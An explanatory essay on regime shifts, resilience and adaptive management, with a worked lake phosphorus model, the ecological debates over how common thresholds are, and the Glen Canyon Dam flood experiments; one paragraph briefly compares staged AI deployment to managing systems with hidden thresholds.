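# Adaptive management of systems prone to regime shifts

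## What regime shifts and adaptive management are

A regime shift is a large, abrupt and lasting change in how a system behaves. Adaptive management is a way of running a system that nobody fully understands. Managers treat each policy partly as an experiment, watch what happens and revise it. Much of the thinking on both came from the same small group of ecologists, who from the late 1960s studied fisheries and forests that kept surprising their managers.

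A lake among farms is the usual example of a regime shift. Each year rain washes some fertiliser into the lake, adding phosphorus, a nutrient that algae need. For decades the phosphorus builds up and the water stays clear. Then, over a summer or two, algae spread through the lake, the water turns green and the plants on the bottom die for lack of light. The lake stays green even after the farmers cut their runoff back to what it was a few years earlier, when the water was still clear.

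The clear lake and the green lake are two *regimes*. A regime is a characteristic way a system behaves, kept in place by feedbacks that reinforce one another. In the clear lake, plants hold down the mud, which keeps the water clear enough for plants to grow. In the green lake, algae shade out the plants, and phosphorus stored in the mud leaks back into the water and feeds more algae. The runoff is the *driver*, the outside pressure on the system. The level of runoff at which the clear regime ends is a *threshold*, or tipping point.

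Cutting the runoff did not help because of *hysteresis*, which means that a system shifts back at a different level of the driver from the one at which it first shifted. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that the lake turned green when the runoff reached 10 tonnes of phosphorus a year. It might not clear again until the runoff fell to 4 tonnes. Between those levels the lake can be clear or green, depending on its history, so cutting the runoff to just below 10 tonnes would leave it green.

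*Resilience* is the amount of disturbance a system can absorb before it changes regime. A storm that stirs up the mud may cloud the water for a few weeks when the runoff is 5 tonnes, but may turn the lake green permanently when the runoff is 9 tonnes. The lake loses resilience as the runoff grows, even though the water on a calm day stays about as clear as before.

Brown and Williams (2015), in *Resilience and Resource Management*, list other cases, including rangeland that switches between grass and woody shrubs under grazing, and North Atlantic cod, which collapsed in the 1990s after overfishing and had not recovered when they wrote. In most of the systems they review, researchers have identified both the slow variables, such as phosphorus in mud, and the fast ones, such as algae, though in some cases this took decades.

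A lake can stay green without showing hysteresis. *Resilience and Stability of Ecological Systems* (Holling, 1973) describes lakes that received sewage until towns diverted it. The lakes returned to less extreme conditions, but slowly, because nutrients had accumulated in the sediment. For the first several years, slow recovery can look the same as hysteresis, even though it calls for patience rather than a much deeper cut in nutrient inputs.

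### Stability and resilience

Holling's 1973 paper introduced resilience in the sense ecologists use. Most theory at the time dealt with systems close to an equilibrium, partly because the mathematics is manageable there, and a good system was one that returned to equilibrium quickly after a disturbance. Holling called this quick return *stability* and used *resilience* for a system's ability to absorb change and still keep the same relationships among its parts. He later called the quick return "engineering resilience", which is often what engineers and disaster planners mean by resilience. Brown and Williams found that the term still had no common definition after more than 40 years of research.

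The distinction matters because the two properties need not go together. By Holling's account, the spruce budworm, an insect that strips the needles from conifers in eastern Canada, had broken out six times since the early 1700s and was exceedingly rare in between. An outbreak kills most of the mature balsam fir but spares much of the spruce and all of the birch. Between outbreaks the fir crowds the other trees, and without the budworm it would eventually push them out. Populations swing enormously, so the forest has low stability, but the swings maintain its mix of species.

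The Great Lakes fisheries had the opposite combination. From 1898 to 1940, fishermen on Lake Michigan caught around six million pounds of lake trout a year. Catches then rose noticeably for four years, but by the 1950s the trout had almost disappeared. The immediate trigger seems to have been the sea lamprey, a parasitic fish that had spread through the lakes by way of a canal, but there were very few lampreys at the time of the collapse. Holling concluded that decades of fishing had already reduced the population's resilience with no obvious signs of trouble, and that if the lamprey had not come, a change in climate or a new competitor would have triggered the collapse instead.

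Before 1930, lake sturgeon, Lake Erie herring and Lake Huron whitefish were each fished heavily, with a long run of high catches followed by a sudden drop. None of the three recovered when fishing then declined. This was not very surprising for sturgeon, which mature late, but herring and whitefish should have returned. The herring had collapsed in the early 1920s, before the worst of the pollution, which weakens the case for pollution as the explanation.

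This evidence is only suggestive, because several causes acted at once and there was no comparable unfished lake to set against Lake Michigan. Holling admitted that his sample was biased, that few cases had long records and that some badly disturbed systems had recovered completely. He also cites stronger evidence from a 17-year experiment on grazing land in the western United States, in which the researcher deliberately varied the number of animals. Once trees and shrubs had grown large and dense enough to take most of the moisture, removing the cattle did not bring back the grass, and the trees had to be removed.

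Fisheries agencies aimed at the maximum sustained yield, the largest catch that a stock can replace year after year, and judged themselves by how steady that catch was. Holling argued that holding a system to a steady maximum could itself erode its resilience, until it collapsed after a chance event that it would once have absorbed. By this reasoning, managers should protect the system's distance from the boundary of its regime, and a constant catch is poor evidence of that distance. Holling recommended keeping options open, preserving variety from place to place, and planning as if future events will be unexpected.

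He also suggested measuring resilience in a model by finding how large a displacement the system can survive and how much the forces acting on it must change before it fails. He conceded that this takes an immense amount of knowledge about the system, more than a manager will usually have.

### Adaptive management

Adaptive management began as an attempt to work with that ignorance. In the late 1960s Holling and the fisheries ecologist Carl Walters started building computer simulations of resource problems in workshops with scientists, managers and policy people. They and their colleagues modelled dozens of cases, from Pacific salmon to ski development in the Austrian Alps. Walters later recalled that they kept finding that hardly anyone studied the processes that mattered most, such as the dispersal of insect pests. These processes showed their effects only over large areas or long periods,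 so studying them was expensive and slow to yield publications.

In *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management*, Holling (1978) and eleven colleagues, including Walters, turned this experience into a procedure. They objected to the habit of designing a dam or pipeline first and reviewing its environmental consequences afterwards. They proposed using ecological understanding from the start and continuing to revise the project once it was running, in a repeated cycle of predicting, acting, monitoring and revising. They did not expect to eliminate uncertainty and thought that trying to do so was often counterproductive.

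In *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, Walters (1986) argued that people learn what a fish stock can withstand mainly by managing it, and that laboratory work and small field trials would not be enough. He also distinguished passive from active adaptive management. In the passive form, managers apply the best current model and correct it when results contradict it, so learning is a by-product. In the active form, they choose some actions in order to learn from them, even if the short-term results are worse.

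The sockeye salmon fishery on the Fraser River in British Columbia illustrates the difference between passive and active management. Records from 1939 to 1973 covered only a limited range of spawning numbers, within which the number of young fish rose roughly in proportion to the number of spawners. Walters drew two curves that fitted these records equally well, one of which predicted larger catches if the fishery let more adults through to spawn. A passive manager who stayed near the usual number might never find out which curve was right, whereas an active manager would let more fish through and count the offspring four years later.

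When Walters and a colleague proposed this, some biologists strongly opposed it. They argued that fishermen would immediately lose catch and perhaps faith in the managers, and that basic research could settle the question without disturbing anything. Walters doubted that research could settle it, because some effects, such as disease on crowded spawning grounds, may appear only when the whole population is large. A study of a few fish in one stream would not reveal them. This is a good argument for experimenting on the whole system, but also a reason to be nervous about it, since any harm that appears only at full scale will affect the whole system.

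### Trial and error needs visible, correctable errors

Governments learn in a similar way, with less mathematics. As Texas Politics' *Theory and Reality in Public Policy Formation* summarises the view of the political scientist Charles Lindblom, administrators take the existing policy, adjust it a little and compare the result, and Lindblom thought this a good thing. They rarely use the method that his *The Science of 'Muddling' Through* (1959) illustrates with an imagined administrator responsible for inflation, who tries to list every relevant value, from full employment to the protection of small savings, and then to rate every possible policy against all of them. An administrator who takes small steps needs no complete theory of the economy, provided that a bad step is recognisable as bad and the next one can correct it.

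Adaptive management depends on the same condition. Holling set out minimum requirements for learning by trial and error: the experiment must leave someone alive to learn from it, it must not change the environment irreversibly, and the experimenter must be willing to start again. He thought that modern projects met these requirements less and less often. Engineers can test the parts of a nuclear plant until they break, but not the whole plant. Even when a project's environmental effects are reversible, people may be unwilling to abandon it because of the money and prestige already invested. *Lessons for Ecological Policy Design* (Clark, Jones and Holling, 1979) borrowed the word "hypotheticality" for this situation, in which a policy remains a hypothesis because nobody dares to test it.

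A regime shift can violate both parts of the proviso. While the lake is clear, each extra tonne of phosphorus looks like a successful trial, so managers see no error to correct. Holling described how small disturbances accumulate without any apparent danger signal until one more increment can "flip" the system into a different mode of behaviour. By then the error is obvious, but hysteresis makes it hard to correct. If the system responds with a delay, managers may pass the threshold and believe for years that they have not. Clark and colleagues concluded that blind trial and error suits a globally stable system, meaning one that recovers from any disturbance, however large. But a system with a hidden threshold looks just like a globally stable one until someone crosses the threshold.

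IIASA, the research institute in Austria that supported much of this work, published *Expect the Unexpected* (1979) as a plain-language summary of the 1978 book. The summary is more optimistic, arguing that an environmental programme has not failed if managers use information from unexpected events to improve their policies. This is reasonable when the programme can apply the lessons later. It does not help people whose only lake has turned green, although the owners of a neighbouring lake may learn from what happened.

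Walters used optimisation methods to compare ways of varying a harvest and found that small changes have practically no value for resolving major uncertainties, because background noise hides their effects. Managers can learn a great deal from large changes, but very large ones carry unacceptable risks. In an ordinary fishery, a manager can look for a level of variation in between. If the system has a hidden threshold, however, nobody knows how large a change is too large, and the smallest informative change may be large enough to cause a regime shift.

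The founders of adaptive management would have expected this, since they developed the method with such systems in mind. The 1978 book calls for policies that "allow trial-and-error to work again", which means keeping mistakes small enough to survive. Clark and colleagues likewise wanted designs that remain safe when they fail, rather than designs meant never to fail. It is still unclear whether anyone can achieve this without knowing roughly where the threshold is.

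The question now arises for artificial intelligence because developers and governments manage much of it in a similar way. They release systems in stages, measure what the systems can do, and plan to tighten controls when a measurement reaches a preset level. If the social and technical changes that AI drives have thresholds like the lake's, those measurements could look acceptable until a shift was already under way. It is not obvious that these changes have such thresholds, and a change can be fast and harmful without one.

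## How a gradual pressure produces an abrupt change

A lake can change suddenly without any sudden cause. The ecologist Stephen Carpenter, the mathematician Donald Ludwig and the economist William Brock showed this in 1999 with a model that tracks one quantity, the phosphorus in the water. In its simple form the model is a single equation:

dx/dt = a − bx + x²/(1 + x²)

Here x is the phosphorus in the water and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. The driver, a, is the inflow of phosphorus from the surrounding land. The term bx is the loss, which grows in proportion to x. *Managing Ecosystem Resources* (Arrow, Daily and colleagues, 2000) explains that some phosphorus flows out, some settles on the bottom, and some is taken up by organisms other than algae.

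The last term is the phosphorus that returns from the mud. Dead algae sink and rot, which uses up the oxygen near the bottom. Without oxygen, the mud releases phosphorus it would otherwise hold, and this feeds more algae. This recycling is slight while x is small, rises most steeply around x = 0.58 and levels off at a maximum of 1. The units are scaled so that recycling runs at half its maximum rate when x = 1, and an inflow of a = 0.07 is 7% of the maximum recycling rate.

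### One lake, worked through

Take a lake with b = 0.52. The phosphorus holds steady when gains equal losses, which means that

a = 0.52x − x²/(1 + x²)

When x rises slightly, the loss rises by 0.52 for each unit of extra phosphorus, whatever the value of x. Recycling rises by 2x/(1 + x²)² for each unit, which is close to zero in very clear water but grows as x increases from there. As long as the extra loss is larger than the extra recycling, x falls back. The two are equal at x ≈ 0.314, and just above that level each bit of added phosphorus releases more from the mud than the lake can lose. Putting this value into the equation gives a ≈ 0.074, the highest inflow at which the lake can stay clear. If the inflow goes any higher, x climbs to about 1.44, where the growth in recycling has slowed enough for the loss to balance inflow and recycling again.

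For each of several inflows, the table gives the levels of x at which the lake can remain steady and the threshold above which it turns green even if the inflow doesn't change.

| Inflow a | Clear regime | Threshold level of x | Green regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | none | none |
| 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.75 | 1.16 |
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.58 | 1.31 |
| 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 1.42 |
| 0.08 | none | none | 1.47 |

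Raising the inflow from 0.03 to 0.07 adds only 0.17 to the phosphorus in a clear lake. The next 0.01 adds about 1.23.

To clear the lake again, managers have to reduce the inflow until the green regime disappears. Above x = 0.58 recycling rises less and less steeply, so the extra recycling per unit of x falls back to 0.52 at x ≈ 0.96. The corresponding inflow is about 0.020, which is 73% below the inflow at which the lake turned green. Just below an inflow of 0.020, x drops from 0.96 to about 0.04. This mechanism explains the hysteresis of the invented lake in the previous section.

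The shift also starts slowly. With the inflow at 0.08, just past the threshold, phosphorus rises at only 0.0065 per unit of time when x is about 0.31, because gains barely exceed losses there. When x reaches 0.96, phosphorus rises about nine times as fast. A lake can therefore be past its threshold and still look much as it did before. The slow start does give managers some chance to reverse a brief overshoot.

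### When the shift is permanent, and when there is none

How a lake responds depends on its loss rate b. Each added unit of phosphorus increases recycling by at most about 0.65 units, which happens at x = 0.58. If b is higher than that, added phosphorus always increases losses more than recycling, so the lake has only one resting level for each inflow and cannot shift abruptly. It can still respond steeply. With b = 0.7, a small increase in inflow near x = 0.58 raises the phosphorus about 14 times as much as it would without recycling. In a few years of data, this could easily be mistaken for a threshold, but cutting the inflow by the same small amount would undo it.

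At the other extreme, a lake can stay green with no inflow. Setting a = 0 and dividing by x gives b = x/(1 + x²). The right-hand side peaks at 0.5, when x = 1. If b is below 0.5, the equation has a solution in the green regime, and recycling alone can keep the lake there. With b = 0.45, a green lake with no inflow settles at x ≈ 1.60. Managers would have to treat the mud or change the lake in some other way to clear it. The lake shifts abruptly but can still recover through lower inflow only if b is between 0.5 and about 0.65.

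Managers would find it hard to tell these lakes apart beforehand. At an inflow of 0.03, a clear lake with b = 0.52 rests at x = 0.066 and one with b = 0.48 rests at 0.074. Ordinary year-to-year variation could hide that difference, yet cutting the inflow can restore the first lake but not the second. Although Arrow and colleagues otherwise favoured moving in small steps and monitoring the results, they warned that in the irreversible case even very cautious adaptive management may fail to keep the lake clear.

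The model treats recycling as a fixed function of the phosphorus in the water, so it omits the phosphorus that accumulates in real lake mud over decades. Carpenter's lecture slides at ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, add separate stores for farm soil and lake sediment. As the sediment store grows, the clear regime loses resilience and the green one gains it, so the thresholds move while managers are trying to find them.

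A treatment plant built in 1973 cut the phosphorus flowing into Shagawa Lake in Minnesota by 80%, according to Meyers, who described the lake for a database of thresholds. By 1981 the oxygen-starved conditions had still not reversed, because phosphorus kept coming out of the sediment. After eight years, it was still unclear whether the lake was recovering slowly or would never recover on its own.

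### Random shocks and pressure that changes too fast

So far, slow pressure has caused the shift by removing the regime the lake was in. Mathematicians call the point where a regime disappears or loses its stability a bifurcation, and they call the resulting shift bifurcation-induced tipping. *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* (Chekroun and Lucarini, 2026) distinguishes it from several other kinds of tipping, two of which matter most here.

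In noise-induced tipping, the regime still exists, but random fluctuations carry the system out of it. In the table, at an inflow of 0.05, storms would have to stir up enough mud to raise x by 0.45 to push the lake into the green regime. At 0.07, a rise of 0.16 would be enough. Both inflows are below the level at which the clear regime disappears, so a manager who stayed within that limit could still lose the clear regime. Chekroun and Lucarini use a separate term, shock-induced tipping, for cases where a single large disturbance causes the shift. The manager's remedy is much the same in both cases, which is to keep a wider margin below the threshold.

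Rate-induced tipping happens when conditions change faster than the system can follow. A ball in a shallow bowl stays there if someone slides the bowl slowly across a table but rolls out if they jerk it, even though the bowl's shape doesn't change.

*Tipping Points and Cascading Transitions* (Fang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates all three kinds of tipping with a climate model whose only variable is the Earth's average temperature. In one run, a parameter that scales the incoming sunlight is slowly reduced until the warm state disappears and the temperature collapses. In another, everything is held fixed except for added random noise, which eventually pushes the planet into a different state. In the rate-induced case, the relationship between the planet's reflectivity and its temperature is gradually altered so that a warm stable state always exists. The temperature follows that state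 as it moves when the rate of change is 0.16 but falls away from it at 0.18, because the critical rate is about 0.175.

The speed of change cannot tip the simple lake model if only the inflow rises. When the inflow grows quickly, the phosphorus in the water lags below its new resting level, which leaves it further from the threshold. Rapid change is dangerous when the lag brings a system closer to the boundary of its regime, as in the climate model. Protecting such a system requires limits on both how far and how fast the driver changes.

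These distinctions also affect monitoring. Many warning methods rely on detecting critical slowing down, in which a system recovers ever more slowly from small disturbances as it approaches a bifurcation. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual reasoning behind critical slowing down does not hold for the other two kinds.

### How often ecologists find thresholds

A model can show that a threshold is possible, but not how many real systems have one. Walker and Meyers (2004), in *Thresholds in Ecological and Social–Ecological Systems*, began collecting published examples in the database that includes Shagawa Lake. Of the 64 examples they had at the time, they classed 24 as irreversible and 32 as reversible, with hysteresis in eight of the reversible ones. Lakes and seas that had turned turbid were the most common kind. In one case, based on work in the Netherlands, lakes turned green at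 about 0.15 milligrams of phosphorus per litre and began to recover only below about 0.10.

The collection cannot show how common thresholds are, because people submitted and published examples that seemed to have one. Some entries were conceptual models without measurements, and few studies had tested a hypothesis stated in advance. Walker and Meyers found no published case in which researchers had predicted a new kind of threshold before a system crossed it. They thought people could sometimes extrapolate from similar systems, such as from one lake to another. They also found that thresholds move. For instance, rangeland with perennial grasses can hold more shrubs before it shifts than rangeland with annual grasses.

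In 2020, nine ecologists, led from the University of Oldenburg, tried to avoid this bias by using data collected for purposes other than finding thresholds. They divided 24 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of many earlier ones) into 36 datasets containing 4,601 results. The results came from field experiments and observations on pressures such as warming, fertiliser, fishing and the loss of species. Each compared a disturbed site with an undisturbed one on a measure such as plant growth.

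The group reasoned that if thresholds are common, sites under weak pressure should respond a little and sites under strong pressure should increasingly fall into a different category. They ran three tests on each dataset:

- In 23 of the 36, the response changed with the strength of the pressure, which would happen with or without a threshold.
- In 8, the spread of responses changed significantly. In three of these it widened only at the very highest pressures and in two it narrowed. That left three that fitted a threshold: mammals under changing land use, corals under warming, and the respiration of microbes under fertiliser.
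- In none did the responses fall into two separate clusters, which would have been the clearest sign of two regimes.

The absence of clusters is weaker evidence against thresholds than it seems. When the Oldenburg group tested its methods on artificial data that contained thresholds, moderate noise was enough to hide the clusters. Pooling data from different systems makes detection even harder, because a hundred lakes that each tip at a different level can together look like one smooth curve. The experiments also rarely lasted longer than some tens of generations of the organisms involved. The group accepted that it had not ruled thresholds out, but argued that an undetectable threshold is a poor basis for policy. It also pointed out that large responses occurred even under weak pressure, where believing in thresholds might make people feel safe.

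Four researchers, three of them at the Stockholm Resilience Centre, replied in 2021 that they would have expected these results. They argued that pooled data will blur thresholds, which differ between places and shift over time, and that this does not cancel the evidence from individual systems. They also argued that people can act on a threshold without knowing where it is. In experiments with fishers in Colombia, knowing that a threshold existed was enough for participants to avoid it.

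The Oldenburg group answered that participants in such experiments know from the start that there is a threshold, which managers of real ecosystems rarely do. It added that official limits tend to become targets, as when governments set fishing quotas at the top of the range that scientists recommend. It also raised publication bias as a concern about the individual cases, because a study that looks for a threshold and finds none is hard to publish, so nobody knows how many searches have failed. *Special feature*, an introduction to a set of papers on long ecological records, offers sediment cores as a further reply, since they show several past reorganisations of ecosystems that short experiments would miss. The cores answer the point about duration but do not settle how common such events are.

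The two sides do not disagree much about what pooled data can reveal. The Stockholm group is right that the synthesis does not refute a well-documented threshold in a particular lake. The Oldenburg group has the stronger argument about how common thresholds are, because a list of positive cases cannot show that.

### The dispute over shallow lakes

Shallow lakes should be the easiest place to settle the matter, since ecologists cite them more often than any other ecosystem as having two regimes. The usual explanation is the feedback between plants and clear water described in the previous section, rather than recycling from the mud. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) adds that the plants take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that graze on algae, and that without plants, fish eat the grazers and stir up the mud. Two lakes with the same phosphorus concentration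 could therefore be in different regimes, one clear and one green.

Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, tested whether shallow lakes occupy two regimes, using data from 780 lakes in Denmark and 122 in the United States. They compared nutrients in the water with chlorophyll-a, a pigment that indicates the amount of algae, for each summer, then averaged over more and more years to remove noise. If the lakes occupy two regimes, averaging should leave two distinct groups, which a single line cannot fit well. Otherwise, the line should fit better as more years are averaged. Simulated lakes with and without two regimes behaved as expected.

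The real lakes behaved like the simulated ones without two regimes. In the 99 lakes with enough data for a five-year average, phosphorus explained 70% of the variation in algae when the researchers used single summers and 83% when they used five-year averages. This improvement counts against two regimes. Single summers from all 902 lakes gave only 44%, but much of the difference between 44% and 83% comes from the change in sample. The algae levels also formed one cluster rather than two.

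The theory predicts two regimes only at intermediate nutrient levels, where there are few data. When Davidson and colleagues restricted the analysis to a middle range, 27 lakes with five-year averages remained, and the lines fitted less well. The test also bears more on Scheffer's mechanism than on the recycling model, in which the phosphorus in the water jumps as the inflow changes gradually. Algae could follow that phosphorus along a straight line while both jumped together, so comparing the two would not reveal the jump. To test for it, researchers would need to compare algae with the inflow, ideally in lakes where the inflow first rises and then falls.

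Evidence from restored lakes is more direct. Removing the fish that eat the grazers often makes a lake much clearer, and early supporters of the theory took this as evidence that the lake had been pushed from one regime into the other. Davidson and colleagues cite long-term records in which such lakes gradually turned green again over five to ten years unless managers had also cut the nutrients, whereas a second stable regime should have lasted longer. They also cite delays of 10 to 15 years before fish and plants responded to a change in nutrients, which is long enough to be mistaken for hysteresis.

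Other recent work still finds separate thresholds for collapse and recovery. *Integrating water depth to predict the threshold of collapse and recovery* reports that bottom plants collapsed when visibility into the water fell to 6% of the lake's depth, and recovered only when it reached 53%. *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) describes a continuing split between researchers who attribute the shifts to slow transitions or outside disturbances and those who see hysteresis in how lakes recover. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) suggests why both groups might be right about different lakes, since whether a lake has two regimes depends on its depth, how well its water mixes and how much conditions fluctuate.

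*Abrupt changes in algal biomass of thousands of US lakes* analyses records from 24,452 lakes over 34 years. In 71% of them the amount of algae changed abruptly but temporarily, and only 13% had the potential for a regime shift. The study concerns the effects of climate, so its figures may not apply to lakes affected by farm runoff. If they are even roughly right, a manager who sees a sudden bloom should usually expect it to pass, but waiting to find out will sometimes allow a regime shift.

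## How adaptive management learns, and its record

Past records often fit two explanations that call for opposite policies. From the mid-1970s, a shrinking share of the young salmon released by hatcheries in British Columbia survived at sea. Over the same years, the hatcheries released more fish, and the ocean's temperatures and currents changed. *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems* (Walters 1997) recounts that supporters of the hatcheries blamed the changes in the ocean, while others suspected that the salmon were crowding one another because the ocean could feed only so many. More analysis of the records could not settle the matter because both possible causes had changed together, so some researchers proposed deliberately varying the number of fish released.

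### One turn of the cycle

Suppose one agency runs the hatcheries, and its objective is the largest catch over the long run. It writes the two explanations as models and gives each a probability, say 50% each for crowding and the ocean. It then works out what each model predicts for each policy it might choose. The numbers here are invented.

| Policy | Average yearly catch if crowding is the cause | Average yearly catch if the ocean is the cause | Expected catch |
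|---|---|---|---|
| Usual release | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Half the usual release | 13 | 5 | 9 |

Halving the number of fish would halve the catch if the ocean is the cause, but would raise it if crowding is the cause, because the remaining fish and wild salmon would survive much better.

A passive manager reads the last column, keeps the usual release and catches about 10. Both models predicted 10, so the probabilities stay at 50% no matter how many years the agency repeats this release.

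An active manager halves the release for a year, expecting to catch 9 and lose 1. Catches vary with the weather, so one year cannot prove anything. Suppose that under the halved release the catch exceeds 9 in 80% of years if crowding is the cause, but in only 20% of years if the ocean is. After a catch above 9, Bayes' rule gives the new probability of crowding:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

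The halved release now has an expected catch of 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 5 = 11.4, so the agency keeps it. After a catch below 9, the probability of crowding falls to 20% and the expected catch to 6.6, so the agency returns to the usual release and its catch of 10. Because the two results are equally likely beforehand, the agency can expect an average of 10.7 a year after the trial instead of 10, and it recovers the lost catch in the second year. If it keeps the halved release, it also continues to learn, since a second good year would raise the probability of crowding to 94%.

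The cut has to be large. A cut one-tenth as large would separate the two predictions by about 0.8 instead of 8, and if catches varied as much, the agency would need about a hundred years of results to learn the same amount.

A trial is also harder to justify when its answer comes slowly. Suppose the trial costs 1 a year for ten years before it gives an answer of the same quality, and then gains 0.7 a year indefinitely. It is worth doing only if the agency discounts future catches by less than about 5.4% a year, or about 2.7% if the answer takes 20 years. Walters noted that fish and bird populations seldom respond fully in less than a decade or two, and that experiments seldom look worthwhile at the discount rates of 3% or more that planners usually apply.

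The calculation also assumes that the agency can undo the trial's effects. If one year of low releases would leave the catch at 5 permanently when the ocean is the cause, the agency could expect at most 9 a year after the trial, and the trial would not be justified whatever the agency learned. Deciding how far to experiment near an unknown threshold is a harder problem of the same kind.

Walters thought irreversible actions were a much worse difficulty than having only one river or lake to experiment on, and he advised looking for a reversible action that imitates the irreversible one. For example, nuclear power plants on the Hudson River were drawing in fish larvae, and environmental groups wanted cooling towers that could cost $1 billion. The plants could instead have coordinated their refuelling shutdowns so that years of high and low larval losses alternated, and biologists could have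 checked whether the fish responded. This would have cost several million dollars a year. Crossing a threshold is much harder to imitate with a reversible action.

### Artificial floods in the Grand Canyon

Glen Canyon Dam, finished in the 1960s, blocks sand carried by the Colorado River and has cut the Grand Canyon's supply to less than 5% of what it was. The remaining sand comes from tributaries such as the Paria River. The canyon's sandbars, which Heinsius (2015) describes as habitat for native fish and campsites for rafters, have been eroding since. Managers can do little about the supply, but to keep more sand above the river's ordinary level, they can release a short flood that lifts it from the riverbed onto the banks.

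Planners based the first flood, in 1996, on a model in which tributary sand built up on the riverbed over several years and was available at any time. Rob Billerbeck of the National Park Service later told KJZZ (2016) that they had thought high water alone would be enough. Surveys and sediment measurements described in *Evaluation of LTEMP sand management*, a US Geological Survey review (Topping, Grams and colleagues, 2026), showed that tributary sand accumulated from year to year only when dam releases were low. The 1996 flood built some bars, but largely by using up old sand. At two places where the sand on the bed was coarse, the flood left only a tenth of the sandbar's volume above the low-water line.

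In 2002 researchers therefore recommended testing floods soon after the Paria delivered a large load of sand. The next flood, in 2004, followed such a delivery and produced the best results of the early floods in the stretch from about 16 to 50 miles below the dam, where the new sand was. Farther downstream there was too little sand. The scientists concluded that no single flood could restore all the bars, and proposed a series of short floods, each following a new supply of sand. A flood in 2008, after another tributary had brought in about 3.7 million tons, worked best in a stretch farther downstream.

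A protocol adopted in 2012 turned these findings into a routine. The Bureau of Reclamation, which runs the dam, tracks the sand that the Paria delivers between July and November and can plan a flood that autumn if there is enough, according to its *Glen Canyon Dam Long-Term Experimental and Management Plan*. The Bureau released floods in November of 2012, 2013, 2014, 2016 and 2018. Heinsius reports that after the first three, at least half of the monitored sandbars had grown.

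Drought then left the reservoir too low for autumn floods. In April 2023, after a winter of unusually low releases had left the sand in place, managers tried a spring flood instead. Grams, Topping and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of controlled floods for sediment management on the Colorado River*, found that it built sandbars at least as well as the autumn floods had. The protocol's autumn window had been narrower than necessary, and managers learned this only because drought forced them to depart from it.

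By most standards this is a successful programme of learning. The managers stated a model, tested it on a whole river, found it wrong and changed the timing of the floods. The results for the sandbars have been poorer. Between 2012 and 2016, by Topping and colleagues' count, the sand reached the trigger level five times and managers released four floods. Sandbars generally gained more sand during the floods than they lost between them. From 2017 to 2025 the sand reached the trigger level five times but managers released only two floods, and erosion generally exceeded the gains. The review concludes that the shortage of floods has also hampered learning. Dam releases and the supply of sand also changed between the two periods, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the floods.

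The Bureau of Reclamation's *LTEMP Experiments Update* (2026) lists 2021, 2022, 2024 and 2025 as years when the trigger was met but no flood followed. The Geological Survey's figures imply only three such years, perhaps because its scientists attribute the 2023 flood to sand from 2022. Having enough sand to meet the trigger makes a flood possible but not mandatory. A technical team and then a leadership team make recommendations, and the Department of the Interior decides.

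The same thing has happened with a more urgent problem, the spread of smallmouth bass, which threaten a protected native fish, the humpback chub. As the reservoir falls, warmer surface water passes through the dam and carries bass with it. The Bureau of Reclamation expects that controlling bass would be difficult, expensive and probably unsuccessful once they were established below the dam, so this is the part of the programme most like a threshold. In 2024 the Bureau released cold water from deeper in the reservoir to cool the river for about 76 miles, at a cost of $19 million in lost power. In 2025 it cooled only about 45 miles, at a cost of $6.5 million. Monitoring found no young bass in either year. This looks like good adaptive management, but the Bureau had also altered a side channel that the bass used, so the cold water may not fully explain the result.

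For 2026 the planning team proposed another cold release, at $24–25 million, and a 12-hour flood in June, at roughly $1 million at most. Most of the team supported the cold release, but views on the flood were mixed. In August, the Associated Press (2026) reported that the Bureau would not release the cold water, because of concerns about hydropower. The following month Walton (2026), in *At Glen Canyon Dam, Trump Administration Privileges Hydropower over Ecosystems*, wrote that the river had met the scientific thresholds for releases but that the administration had decided against them. A summer without cold water does test whether the releases are needed to keep the bass out, but if the bass breed, the managers may not be able to use what they have learned.

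The programme has had smaller surprises too. In 2018, 2019 and 2020 the Bureau held weekend water levels steady from May to August so that insect eggs along the shore would not dry out. Biologists expected more midges, an important food for fish. Caddisflies became more common along the whole river, but midge numbers did not rise, a failure that was informative because the prediction had been written down.

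### How often programmes reach an experiment

Few adaptive management programs get as far as Glen Canyon's. Walters had taken part in 25 attempts over 20 years to plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts. Only seven led to fairly large experiments, and he considered only two of those well designed, with adequate controls and repetition. In two other cases, nobody could find a practical experiment. The rest ended without result or got stuck building and refining models.

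Walters thought that some agencies kept modelling because they believed a sufficiently detailed model could replace the experiment. At one workshop, an official called the simple models under discussion "toy models" that "real models" would eventually replace. But more detail can make predictions worse, because each added process needs numbers that field data barely support. A fish population model, for example, multiplies the survival rates of eggs, fry and juveniles, so a large error in any one rate causes a large error in the result. Walters still thought models were useful for ruling out possibilities. On the Kootenai River, below a dam in Montana, a model showed that if the loss of backwater habitat had caused the sturgeon's failure to reproduce, the failure would have begun many years earlier than it did. Managers therefore avoided spending money on restoring backwaters for the sturgeon.

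Cost was another obstacle, although Walters suspected it was often an excuse. He pointed out that power companies compared the cost of an experiment with the cost of carrying on as before, which might not remain possible. If the Hudson plants faced even a 10% chance of having to build $1 billion cooling towers, the expected cost of carrying on was $100 million.

He was harsher about the agencies and scientists. Officials believed that admitting uncertainty would damage their credibility, and researchers defended their own projects. Delay was often rational for politicians, because an experiment drew criticism immediately and a slow decline could be left to a successor. On the Columbia River, the authorities gave up more than $40 million worth of power a year to raise spring flows for young salmon, but did not arrange to test whether this worked. Walters suggested switching the higher flows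 on and off in two-year blocks, which would have been cheaper and more informative.

He found it hardest to resolve conflict among people who all wanted to protect nature. Some species had benefited from the dams and levees. In the Everglades, the endangered snail kite had flourished in an artificially managed pool, and restoring the natural flow might harm it. A compromise could fail everyone. Below the Kootenai dam, for example, a moderate spring flood might be large enough to hurt the trout but too small to help the sturgeon.

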